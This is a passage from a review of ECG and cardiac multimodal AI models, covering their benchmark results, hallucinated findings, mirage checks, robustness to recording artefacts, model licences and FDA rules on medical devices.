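Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal models detect ECG features well but lack medical knowledge, while general models have the knowledge but tend to report features that aren't there. The scores support the claim about knowledge, but the claim about detection is weaker because the share of findings confirmed was similar for three of the models and highest for Gemini. The signal models' apparent advantage comes mostly from two high scores on the strict measure, 25% for QoQ-Med on heart rhythms and 30% for OpenTSLM on wave shapes. That measure also favours short reasoning traces, because every finding in a trace must be true for it to pass. If 60% of a model's findings are true, a trace with two findings passes 36% of the time and one with six passes 5% of the time.

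The published examples show both kinds of failure. Claude correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep Q waves (downward dips before the main spike) that were not in the recording. OpenTSLM correctly identified inverted T waves but did not link them to thickened heart muscle. Xu and colleagues suspect that Claude reached the diagnosis first and then fabricated the evidence. That is plausible, but they didn't test what the answer depended on by altering the signal or the trace.

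This is also one of the few independent tests of QoQ-Med. On 800 ECGs covering eight diagnoses, the model was right 14% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight at random.

### Whole chains of reasoning

Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, tested reasoning by asking about it one step at a time. They used 6,443 cases covering 17 diagnoses, including several kinds of heart attack. Each case starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ECG shows left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the heart's lower left chamber. The model then goes through four steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires:

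1. Choose the criterion to check, here the QRS duration.
2. Say whether the finding is present, here whether the QRS complex is too long.
3. Locate the evidence by picking the right leads, the right stretch of the recording or the range that contains the measurement, such as 140 to 150 milliseconds.
4. Decide whether the diagnosis is confirmed, ruled out or in need of further findings.

The steps then repeat for the next finding, such as a notch in the QRS complex in the leads that face the heart's left side. A case has about 11 questions on average, and one wrong answer ends the chain. The table gives results for the PTB-XL cases. Results for the other source, MIMIC-IV-ECG, were similar.

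| | First diagnosis correct | Whole chain correct | Final decision correct when given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 34.5% |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 67.3% |
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 22.6% |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2% | 0.7% | 37.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 55.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% |
| Hulu-Med 32B | 57.1% | 2.9% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 59.4% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 85.7% |
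| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 92.0% |
| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 33.7% |

The completion rate is a harsh measure because errors compound across a chain. A model that got each of 11 questions right 80% of the time would complete 9% of its chains. At 95%, it would complete 57%. People can still do much better than the models. A general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist each answered 73 of the PTB-XL cases and completed 56% and 71% of the chains, respectively. Each got 86% of the first diagnoses right. On the same cases, ECG-R1 got 85% of the first diagnoses right but completed 8% of the chains.

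Accuracy by type of question, on those 73 cases, shows where the chains break:

| Question | Guessing | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | – | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 50% | 73% | 61% | 90–93% |
| In which leads? | – | 54% | 68% | 98–100% |
| In which stretch of the recording? | about 25% | 26% | 53% | 99–100% |
| In which range is the measurement? | 20% | 30% | 36% | 95–100% |
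| Is the diagnosis settled? | 33% | 36% | 67% | 87–92% |

The models can mostly identify what to look for but have difficulty finding it in the ECG. ECG-R1 did no better than chance at picking the part of the recording that showed the relevant wave. Removing the multiple-choice options for locations and measurements made little difference, so the options were not the main problem.

Some of ECG-R1's low completion rate comes from the answer format. Even when Oh and colleagues supplied every earlier step correctly, the model often replied that it needed further findings, so it could not have completed more than about 23% of the chains. When they supplied all the findings and allowed only "yes" or "no", its accuracy was about 90%. The benchmark also gave GEM and ECG-R1 only the ECG image, although both can take the signal, which might have helped with measurements. Neither the answer format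 nor the missing signal explains why ECG-R1 could not find the right wave in a clear image.

Oh and colleagues then withheld the ECG or replaced it with another patient's. ECG-R1's accuracy on the first question fell from 86% to 50% with no ECG and 54% with the wrong one, and GEM's fell to about 55% in both cases. So these models use the ECG for their overall diagnosis. But without the right ECG, they still kept 72% to 91% of their original progress through the four steps. Oh and colleagues infer that the models form a general impression of the ECG and get little from its details. These percentages somewhat overstate how little the models use the details, because choosing the right criterion takes textbook knowledge and no ECG.

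Gemini 3 Flash still completed 5.4% of the chains when given another patient's ECG, compared with 6.8% when given the right one. In many cases the correct diagnosis is "no", and another patient's ECG will usually lack the abnormality too, so some of these successes don't require the right patient's ECG.

### When the model also has the written record

The benchmark withholds the patient's record, but a model in an emergency department would have both the record and the ECG. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether the ECG still matters when the model also has the record. The problem here is that a model receives an ECG and gains nothing from it, whereas in image mirages, models describe something they never received.

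They gave models the information available 90 minutes after a patient arrived, including vital signs and laboratory results, along with a picture of the ECG. One task was to predict admission to intensive care. The other was to predict six kinds of deterioration within 24 hours, such as cardiac arrest. Each test set had about 6,000 visits. The researchers kept the text the same and compared three conditions: the patient's own ECG, an ECG from a patient with a different outcome, and no ECG. If R is the average prediction error, a model benefits from the right ECG only if:

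R(own ECG) < R(other patient's ECG) and R(own ECG) < R(no ECG)

The comparison with no ECG is not enough by itself, because a model can improve when it receives any ECG at all.

None of the four models tested without extra training met the condition for intensive care. All four did slightly worse with the patient's own ECG than with someone else's. For deterioration, only the two Qwen models did better with the patient's own ECG. These results are hard to interpret because at least one model could barely do the task. Qwen3.5-4B's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for intensive care was 52% to 53% in all three versions of the test, and guessing gives 50%. A model that can't predict the outcome from either the ECG or the record is not relying on the record in place of the ECG.

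The fine-tuned version of the same model gives better evidence. Liang and colleagues trained it with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. They compared this with their own remedy, visual prompt tuning. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Task and training | Own ECG | Other patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Intensive care: visual prompts | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
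| Deterioration: LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Deterioration: visual prompts | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

With LoRA, the model learned to predict intensive care fairly well but gained nothing from the ECG. Anyone who saw only the 74.7% result could reasonably have assumed that the model combined the two sources.

Visual prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and adds four trainable lists of numbers in front of the image tokens. The text tokens can't access these lists directly, so the lists can affect the answer only through the image. The model first learns to predict outcomes from matched records and ECGs. A second stage then increases this margin:

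m = log p(correct answer | own ECG) − log p(correct answer | other patient's ECG)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 with the right ECG and 0.6 with the wrong one, m is 0.15. Training can increase m by raising the first probability or lowering the second, but only raising the first helps patients. For deterioration, the second stage produced mostly the useful change, raising accuracy with the right ECG by 4.1 points and lowering accuracy with the wrong one by 1.6.

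The remedy makes the model depend on the right ECG, but not enough to make it a better predictor than the LoRA version. For intensive care, it was 4 points less accurate with the ECG than the LoRA version was without one. The ECG may add little to the record for this task, in which case ignoring it is not a serious fault. But it would be serious for a patient whose record looks unremarkable and whose ECG shows a heart attack. Such patients would barely affect an average over 6,000 visits, so they need a separate test set.

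### ECG-R1's answer to hallucination

Jin and colleagues blame hallucination mainly on poor training text. Oh and colleagues report that a language model wrote PULSE's training answers without access to the ECG signals. GEM's training text was based on real measurements, but GPT-4o decided what they meant. For ECG-R1, Jin and colleagues added rules from a cardiology textbook, such as that a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds is wide. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then used the measurements and rules to write 30,000 reasoning traces. In a comparison on the same recordings, training on these traces gave a diagnostic accuracy of 79.3%, while training on GEM's explanations gave 74.3%.

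DeepSeek never received the ECG itself. Its prompt included the official report as an "answer key" and an instruction to write as if it were reading the ECG for the first time. Its reasoning traces therefore justify a known diagnosis, as in OpenMedReason, though here DeepSeek had real measurements to draw on.

The second change, modality dropout, deals with missing inputs. During training, ECG-R1 received only the picture a quarter of the time, only the signal a quarter of the time, and both otherwise. When the picture was missing, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 36.8% without modality dropout, but only from 80.3% to 77.9% with it. Modality dropout lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when both inputs were present, which is small compared with the gain when the picture was missing.

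Jin and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss is at most 1/α times the average training loss, where α is the probability of the rarest input arrangement. In their settings, the rarest arrangement is both inputs in swapped order, with a probability of 0.05, so the worst-case loss could be up to 20 times the average. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the theorem, but it covers only cases where one of two versions of the same recording is missing, and doesn't show what the model does when both are missing.

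The third change is a reward for evidence:

reward = format + diagnosis + evidence

The diagnosis part is the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the report, divided by the number of distinct labels across the two. For the evidence part, DeepSeek picks up to three key phrases from each step of the reference trace, and the model's score for that step is the fraction it reproduces. If a step's phrases are "left axis deviation", "prolonged QRS duration" and "rSR' pattern" and the model writes two of them, it scores 0.67. Because the formula only compares text with text, a model that wrote the usual phrases for its chosen diagnosis would do well without finding anything in the signal.

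ECG-R1 did best of the three ECG models in Jin and colleagues' own evaluation, with a diagnostic accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 74.7% for GEM and 66.1% for PULSE. But the grader was DeepSeek, which had also written ECG-R1's training traces. With GLM-5 as the grader, ECG-R1 still led GEM on diagnosis, by 83.3% to 79.0%. For citing the right evidence in the right leads, DeepSeek scored ECG-R1 higher than GEM, by 5.81 to 4.41, but GLM-5 scored GEM higher, by 4.87 to 4.66. Neither grader received the ECG. Ratings of 100 cases by four cardiologists are better evidence of a real improvement. They gave ECG-R1 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.89 for GEM.

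In one published case, ECG-R1 missed a prolonged QT interval that was listed in the official report. A prolonged QT interval means that the heart's lower chambers take too long to recover, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and several common drugs make it worse. ECG-R1's trace gives the corrected interval as about 440 milliseconds and describes this as normal. GEM reported a prolonged interval but also claimed that one lead had no QRS complexes. Jin and colleagues don't mention the missed QT interval when they discuss the case, but they do list QT measurement among ECG-R1's limitations.

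Oh and colleagues provide the best test of whether the evidence reward worked, because they check answers against measured features of the signal. ECG-R1 completed 5.9% of the PTB-XL chains before reinforcement learning and 6.4% afterwards. Its average progress through the four steps was 1.79 both times. ECG-R1 diagnoses better than its predecessors, makes fewer factual errors and copes with a missing picture, which addresses part of the criticism, but it has not been shown to base its statements about particular waves on those waves.

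### From stored ECGs to the bedside

All these tests used stored recordings, and the benchmark used unusually clean ones. Oh and colleagues left out noisy recordings, patients with complicated combinations of conditions, and borderline measurements, such as a PR interval of 205 milliseconds, just over the limit of 200. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. They describe the benchmark as a test of minimum competence, so the low scores were on easy cases.

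Noise on an ECG can look like disease. A shivering patient's muscles add a fine tremor that can resemble atrial fibrillation, and breathing makes the baseline drift, which can seem to raise or lower the ST segment. Cardiologists make these mistakes too. Xu and colleagues found reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG that described ST changes which the team's physicians attributed to interference. Models trained on such reports may learn the same mistakes.

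Misplaced electrodes are harder to notice, because the recording can look perfectly clean. The limb leads are differences between the voltages at the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL):

I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA

If a nurse swaps the arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III trade places. A model might then report a heart attack in the wrong part of the heart or an abnormal electrical axis. Placing the chest electrodes too high can also produce a pattern that looks like an old heart attack.

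ECG-R1's rules include a check for swapped arm electrodes, but its training may have made it overconfident about recording quality. DeepSeek wrote the traces without seeing the recordings, using only measurements and a report that sometimes included a quality warning. Three of the four published ECG-R1 traces open with "good technical quality with a stable baseline", and the fourth reports no significant interference. These descriptions may be accurate, but a model could easily learn to open this way regardless of the recording's quality.

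ECG machines also differ. Some filter out slow drift more aggressively, which can distort the ST segment. Some hospitals print at 50 millimetres per second and others at 25. If a model assumed 25 for a trace printed at 50, it would measure a normal 90-millisecond QRS complex as 180 milliseconds. In each of its four published reasoning traces, ECG-R1 either states a speed of 25 or doesn't check the speed.

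Photographs of paper ECGs have creases, shadows and distortion. If the camera angle stretches the picture by 10%, a QRS complex of 110 milliseconds appears to last 121, just over the limit for a wide complex. A doctor can correct for this by counting the grid squares, but a model that learned typical widths from flat, computer-drawn pictures may not. According to the review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026), PULSE's developers added realistic flaws to its training pictures. But those pictures were synthetic, and so were ECG-R1's.

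Few published studies appear to measure how well these models perform with swapped electrodes, unfamiliar machines or real photographs. Some of these tests would be easy to run. Researchers could use the equations above to simulate swapped arm electrodes on any stored recording, and could print a few hundred ECGs, photograph them on a ward and count how many diagnoses change. They should run the same recordings through the rule-based software built into ECG machines, which, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, is still the clinical standard for automated reading.

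## MARCUS: a cardiac model tested at a second hospital

MARCUS, a heart model from Stanford University, answers questions about ECGs, echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) and heart MRI scans. Its developers trained it on Stanford data and then tested it on patients from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). QoQ-Med lacks this kind of evidence from a second hospital. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, posted March 23, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy held up at UCSF on each type of exam separately, but its result for patients with several types of exam comes only from Stanford.

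### Three experts and an orchestrator

MARCUS has a separate expert model for each kind of test, whereas QoQ-Med puts every input into one model. Each expert started as a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller version of QoQ-Med-7B's starting model. The training data were 249,785 ECGs, 1.27 million images from 10,823 ultrasound studies and 12.2 million images from 9,473 MRI studies, according to AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the guide to the team's openly licensed code.

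Software called the orchestrator coordinates the experts. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient's heart is failing. The orchestrator might split this into three questions: whether the ECG shows an old heart attack, how well the left ventricle pumps on ultrasound, and whether the MRI shows a scar. It sends each question to the matching expert, scores its confidence in each answer and combines the answers into one. The experts read only these tests, so MARCUS doesn't use the patient's history or blood results unless someone types them into the question.

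MARCUS reads ECGs as pictures. Software draws each digital recording at a fixed 25 millimetres per second, which avoids differences in printout speed. For ultrasound and MRI, other software picks out the important views and tiles them into a single video. The MRI step relies on the labels the scanner attaches to each series of images. Hospitals often label these differently, so this is one place where a model could fail at a new hospital.

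Training had up to three stages. The team first matched the image encoder to the vocabulary of medical reports, then trained each expert on questions and answers, and finally used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that QoQ-Med's developers modified. The released ECG expert was trained without GRPO. As with QoQ-Med, the GRPO reward depends only on choosing the correct option, not on whether the model used the image.

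### Where the questions and answers came from

The team used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from physicians' reports. With prompts that physicians had reviewed, the model extracted a finding from each report and wrote wrong options to go with it. The correct answers also came from the reports, so a high score means that MARCUS's answers matched what the physicians had written. The test could not show that MARCUS was better than those physicians.

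Language models also graded the answers. According to the *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, which documents the tests, a GPT model marks each multiple-choice answer as correct, incorrect or excluded, and excluded questions don't count towards accuracy. A GPT model also compares each free-text answer with the physician's report and scores it from 1 to 5. The default grader is GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't receive the image.

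A model could score well on the released benchmark without reading the heart tests. The team added an option, "None of the other options", which is the correct answer to about half of the ultrasound questions and two-thirds of the MRI questions. If this option appears in every question, a model that always picks it would score 67% on MRI. If it appears only where it is correct, as in the two published examples, a model that picks it whenever it appears would get all of those questions right. It is unclear from the documentation whether the accuracies in the paper include these questions.

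The other is text clues. The team removed a question only if all three general models could answer it without the image. This filter is weaker than the B-Clean method in the Mirage study, which removes a question if any one model gets it right. If each of three models independently had a 70% chance of answering a question from its text, all three would succeed only about 34% of the time, so the question would usually stay in.

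The filter also puts two of the comparison models at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the three models used to decide which questions to remove. In the evaluation framework, the filter removed about 17% of ECG questions. Restoring them would raise GPT-5's ECG score by 9 percentage points if it answered them all correctly. AshleyLab's guide implies that the filter removed 40%, which would make the maximum gain 21 points. Neither gain would eliminate MARCUS's lead.

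### Results at the two hospitals

The table gives multiple-choice accuracy. The scores for the general models are for Stanford, worked out from the gaps that AshleyLab reports.

| Test | MARCUS, Stanford | MARCUS, UCSF | GPT-5 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 87% | 91% | 48% | 47% |
| Ultrasound | 67% | 86% | 34% | 23% |
| MRI | 88% | 85% | 58% | 44% |
| Combined cases | 70% | – | 22% | 27% |

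The test sets seem to be small, although the team describes a benchmark of 1.6 million questions. *MCQ Diagnostic Accuracy on Stanford ECG (test)*, a table that the website Wizwand extracted automatically from the paper, lists 50 questions. Wizwand's tables for ultrasound and MRI also list 50 each. For combined cases, Wizwand lists 38 questions for MARCUS, 40 for GPT-5 and 34 for Gemini. Automatic extraction can make mistakes, but the general models' scores agree closely with the gaps AshleyLab reports.

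The differing totals for combined cases suggest that the grader excluded different questions for different models. MARCUS answered 28 of 38 combined-case questions correctly, or 73.7%. The same 28 correct answers out of 40 would give the published 70%.

Even with so few questions, MARCUS's lead over general models is far too large to be chance. GPT-5 got 9 of its 40 combined questions right. The differences between hospitals, however, could be chance. If UCSF's tests were a similar size, the 4-point rise on ECGs amounts to two questions.

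Chance would rarely produce a rise as large as the 19 points on ultrasound, even with only 50 questions at each hospital, and models usually do worse on patients from elsewhere. The most likely reason for the rise is that the UCSF questions were easier, perhaps because the recordings were clearer or the reports described more obvious findings. GPT-5's scores on the same questions would help settle this, because an easier test should raise them too.

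MARCUS did worse on free-text answers, averaging 3.65 out of 5 on ECGs, 2.91 on MRI and 2.41 on ultrasound. On the team's scale, 3 means that the answer has the key finding but lacks important details, and 2 means that it is substantially incomplete or contains a significant error. O'Sullivan and colleagues emphasise that these scores are 1.7 to 3.0 times those of the general models. That ratio is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so even a model that gets every answer wrong averages 1. The free-text scores are probably a better guide to clinical use than the multiple-choice ones, because a doctor asking a question on a ward has no list of options.

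### One hundred patients on a ward

Suppose a ward has 100 patients who have had several kinds of heart test, and a doctor asks MARCUS one question about each patient. At 70% accuracy, 30 of the answers are wrong. If the 70% was measured on 40 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the number of wrong answers could be from about 18 to 45.

Some of the 70 correct answers would be lucky guesses. With four options, a model that could work out the answer for 60 patients and guessed for the other 40 would also score 70% on average. Without the options, the doctor might get closer to 60 right answers. The general models scored 22–28%, which is what guessing would produce, so the paper's claim of "nearly triple" their accuracy is a comparison with guessing.

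Most patients also need more than one answer. If a diagnosis depended on three questions, and each answer independently had a 70% chance of being right, all three would be right for only about 34 of the 100 patients. Mistakes tend to cluster in patients who are hard to diagnose, so the true figure would probably be higher.

The doctor's main difficulty is that the 30 wrong answers look like the 70 right ones. The orchestrator's confidence score could help. If it flagged 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the doctor would have 70 unflagged answers, of which 10 were wrong. These flagging rates are hypothetical. Knowing the real ones would help a hospital more than another percentage point of accuracy. Some errors would also do more harm than others. Missing a clot in the heart could lead to a stroke, while calling a mildly enlarged chamber "moderately" enlarged may not change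 the patient's care.

### The check for mirages

Six of the eight authors of the Mirage study also worked on MARCUS, including the lead authors of both papers. The orchestrator includes their remedy for the problem they described, which works in three steps:

1. It rewords the question in three ways, sends each version to the expert and compares the replies.
2. It sends the question again without the image. If the expert gives a similar and equally confident reply, the orchestrator flags the answer as a possible mirage.
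3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the reworded replies agree and how much the reply changed when the image was missing. If the score is low, MARCUS declines to answer or adds a warning.

The first step can catch an expert that is guessing at random, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. The second step is more valuable because it should catch failed uploads. If the expert never receives the image, its replies with and without it should match, and the orchestrator should flag them. This step would probably miss an ECG from the wrong patient, because removing that ECG would still change the reply. Each question needs at least four calls to an expert, or twelve if it involves all three experts.

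The team reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, about 38% for GPT-5 and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evaluation framework defines the rate as:

mirage rate = cases where the model reports an absent finding both with and without the image / all cases where the finding is absent

This definition is close to the rule the orchestrator uses to withhold answers. The reported rate is 0% "by design" because the software suppresses replies that are similar with and without the image. The result therefore shows that the filter runs as intended, but it is weak evidence that the experts themselves resist mirages. The general models had no such filter, so running GPT-5 behind the same orchestrator would be a fairer comparison.

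The definition also leaves out several kinds of error. If an expert invents a raised ST segment when it has the ECG but gives no finding without it, the error does not count as a mirage. A confident report of a normal heart does not count either, because the definition covers only abnormal findings. Asadi and colleagues did count such reports when the image was missing.

A filter can reach 0% by withholding too much. Some correct answers are the same with and without the image, and the orchestrator could withhold them. To judge the filter, a hospital would need to know how many answers the filter withheld, how many of those were correct, and how many false findings it let through.

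### What the UCSF test adds

MARCUS's expert models kept their accuracy on another hospital's recordings, which is evidence against the worst failures that can occur when a model moves to a new hospital. The test had no failure like the file-format problem in the kidney ultrasound trial, even though the MRI software depends on labels that vary between hospitals.

Stanford and UCSF are both large academic centres in the San Francisco Bay Area, with specialist staff and modern equipment, so a small hospital with an older ultrasound machine and less experienced operators would be a harder test. All the data were stored recordings, and nobody used the model's answers to make decisions about patients. The comparison with general models is also out of date, because OpenAI and Google have since replaced the versions tested.

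Outsiders can check only part of the UCSF results. The released benchmark includes UCSF questions for ultrasound and MRI but none for ECGs or combined cases, and all its free-text questions come from Stanford.

Specialist training does not guarantee that a heart model will work elsewhere. In *Learning Where to Look*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three other specialist heart MRI models on a public dataset. Their average balanced accuracies on six yes-or-no tasks were 68%, 58% and 47%, the last no better than guessing. These scores may understate the models' ability, because Guo and colleagues were promoting their own model and at least one of the three was not designed mainly to answer questions. When they tested their own model on patients from an outside hospital, they scored the same answers twice, once against measurements from the images and once against the clinical reports.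 MARCUS's developers used only reports, so part of any difference in MARCUS's scores between Stanford and UCSF could come from how physicians at each hospital write reports.

### General models on full heart MRI studies

An independent test supports the finding that general models read heart MRI poorly. *CardioLens* (2026), released in June by a team that included doctors at Beijing Anzhen Hospital, uses 473,896 image slices from 585 patients. The images were not public, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. A full heart MRI exam includes videos of the beating heart, scans with a contrast dye that reveals scars, and images of blood flow and swelling. The team tested 24 models on 13,494 questions at three levels: identifying single findings, writing a report, and diagnosing the patient.

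Most models had an F1 below 30% on diagnosis. QoQ-Med-7B was among the best at identifying findings, with an F1 of 58.8%, though about half of the findings it reported were wrong. Its F1 fell to 49.7% on reports and 20.5% on diagnosis. The size of this drop is hard to interpret because the three levels have different numbers of possible answers. But three models diagnosed much more accurately when the researchers gave them the correct findings in writing, so their main weakness was in reading the images.

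Some models relied heavily on the most common diagnosis, as QoQ-Med appeared to do on several of its own benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 50.8% of the diagnosis questions correctly, compared with the 47% it would get by always choosing the most common answer. In one run, Gemma diagnosed heart muscle disease not caused by blocked arteries in 53% of people with normal hearts and 88% of people whose disease was caused by blocked arteries.

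The researchers also checked whether the models needed to see more of each scan. Increasing the number of slices from 8 to 128 changed the F1 for identifying findings by less than 1.5 points in all five models. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than the best small medical models at this level, though the team tested these three on only 100 patients.

*CardioLens* did not include MARCUS. The data from those 100 patients and the weights of MARCUS's MRI expert are now public, so another group could test that model on scans from a different country. Because the diagnoses come from discharge records, the test would also show how well the model agrees with the hospital's final conclusion, not just with the wording of a scan report.

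## The legal status of a model released for research only

Any hospital with a suitable computer can download QoQ-Med and run it on patients' scans, but its developers, Dai and colleagues, advise against this. They write in the model card, the page that describes a model on a download site, that QoQ-Med is for research only, that it is not suitable for clinical use before extensive real-world testing such as human trials, and that federal agencies have not approved it.

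The research-only note is legal evidence of what the developers intended. This matters because the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all decide whether software is a medical device mainly from its intended use. The note doesn't block the download or make clinical use illegal. If a hospital uses the model clinically despite the note, most of the legal consequences follow from the hospital's own intention.

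The rest of the card is less cautious. It recommends versions made by other users that run in ordinary chat programs without coding or special hardware, and its sample code prompts the model to describe a medical image. A doctor who installs one of those versions from inside a chat program may never see the note.

### Five models and their terms

Developers of similar models have chosen quite different terms. The table compares QoQ-Med and MARCUS with Google's MedGemma 1.5; UniReason-Med, which is built on the same Alibaba model as QoQ-Med-7B; and Netra-Med, which one developer made by further training the medical model Hulu-Med.

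| Model | Licence or terms | Access | Position on clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med | None in the card's text | Open | Unsuitable before extensive real-world testing |
| MARCUS | MIT licence, with Alibaba's terms for the base model | Open | Research and "clinical decision support assistance" only |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Google's own terms | Users accept the terms first | Developers must adapt and validate it; outputs not meant to inform diagnosis directly |
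| UniReason-Med | Apache 2.0 licence | Open | Not a medical device; no use in patient care |
| Netra-Med | Non-commercial research only | Users log in and confirm four statements | Not a medical device; no use in clinical decisions |

*Netra-Med-V3-7B* has the strictest gate. On the model's page, dipankar500 asks users to confirm that they will do only non-commercial research, keep the model out of patient care, follow the rules on its training data and not try to identify anyone from its outputs. Nobody appears to check these answers, so the gate works mainly by making people read the conditions.

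Restrictions on downloading a model can also be bypassed. Google asks people to accept its terms before they download MedGemma from its official page, but a user has reposted the model card with loading instructions (zero0303, in *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*). The copy refers to Google's terms but shows no request to accept them.

### Open licences and research-only notes

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose, including medicine, which seems to conflict with a research-only note. The *UniReason-Med* model card, by ifms111, combines an Apache licence with a statement that the model must not be used for diagnosis, treatment decisions or patient care.

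The licence and the note can coexist because the licence gives permission under copyright law, while the note describes the purpose of the release. A hospital that used UniReason-Med on patients would probably not infringe the developer's copyright, since the licence has no exception for medicine. It could still break medical device law, which a copyright holder cannot waive. Netra-Med, however, bans clinical use as a condition of access, so a hospital that used it on patients might also breach an agreement with the developer.

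O'Sullivan and colleagues limit MARCUS to "research use and clinical decision support assistance only". Helping doctors with decisions about patients is a medical purpose, so this wording could count as evidence that MARCUS is a medical device. Their suggested text for the user interface also invites people to upload a heart MRI video and "ask diagnostic questions". They add that MARCUS does not replace professional judgement or FDA-cleared devices, but a product can have a medical purpose without replacing either.

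Even permission to copy a model can be uncertain. MARCUS's MIT licence covers the team's own work, but its expert models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose licence allows only non-commercial use. A private hospital would have to comply with both licences.

The law is unsettled on whether a model inherits obligations from its training data. Netra-Med's developer argues that it does, and restricts the model partly because 8.8% of its training examples came from MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection available only to approved researchers. Google also trained MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, but invites developers to build healthcare applications with the model. Google may have obtained separate permission, or it may take a different view of what a model inherits.

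### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. The core of the definition, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and those meant for treatment or prevention. A general image viewer becomes a device if its maker sells it for finding tumours, but not just because someone could use it to look at an X-ray.

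The FDA doesn't have to accept the maker's description of a product. Its regulations refer to "objective intent", which it can infer from labels, advertising, statements by the maker's representatives, and the product's design and distribution. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its features alone suggest clinical decision-making.

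The note, the free release and the academic setting all suggest that QoQ-Med has a research purpose, but its developers call it a clinical model, and MIT Media Lab's article describes how it could help a rural doctor. Research still seems the better reading, because that use is a hope for the future and the card rules out clinical use for now. The case for a research purpose is weaker for MARCUS, because its stated purpose already includes decision support.

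### The exemption for decision-support software

In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
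3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A multimodal clinical model fails the first criterion, which concerns images and signals, because it is built to analyze them. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, counts X-rays, scans, skin photographs and tissue slides as medical images, and an ECG waveform as a pattern. Measuring a structure on a scan or detecting an abnormal rhythm counts as analysis. The guidance is not legally binding, but the criterion is in the statute.

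A reasoning trace can't exempt a model that reads images from device regulation. The trace seems to show the basis for a recommendation, which is relevant to the fourth criterion, but the model still fails the first. For text-only software, a trace might help meet the fourth criterion, but the FDA asks for much more, including a description of the data and validation results, and a warning when inputs are missing or corrupted. A model that describes an X-ray it never received conceals the missing input instead of warning about it.

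Converting an ECG into text probably wouldn't avoid the problem either. Under the guidance, a file listing a patient's genetic variants counts as a pattern, even though software has already turned the original signal into text. An ECG coded as a series of heights and time gaps, like the one described earlier in this report, would presumably count as one too.

Some software that never processes the ECG waveform is also a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the FDA, gives an example much like the patient with chest pain. The software combines an ECG report that mentions a raised ST segment with blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. It fails the third and fourth criteria because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely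 too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when a doctor has no time to check it.

The 2026 guidance loosens oversight of software for less urgent decisions. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Software could therefore turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The FDA would still regulate software that also analyzed the scan to produce those findings.

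Developers who accept that they are making a device now have less guidance. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, 2026. The decision-support guidance it reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### Investigational devices and "research use only"

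Researchers can test a device on patients before the FDA has authorised it for sale. The FDA's investigational device rules cover research on one or more people that aims to find out whether a device is safe or effective. How much permission the researchers need depends on the risk:

- **Exempt studies.** A diagnostic device can be exempt if the test is non-invasive, puts no energy into the body, and doctors confirm the diagnosis with an established method. An ethics board normally still reviews the study.
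- **Non-significant-risk studies.** The researchers need approval from an ethics board, and have to follow rules on consent, monitoring and records. They don't need to apply to the FDA.
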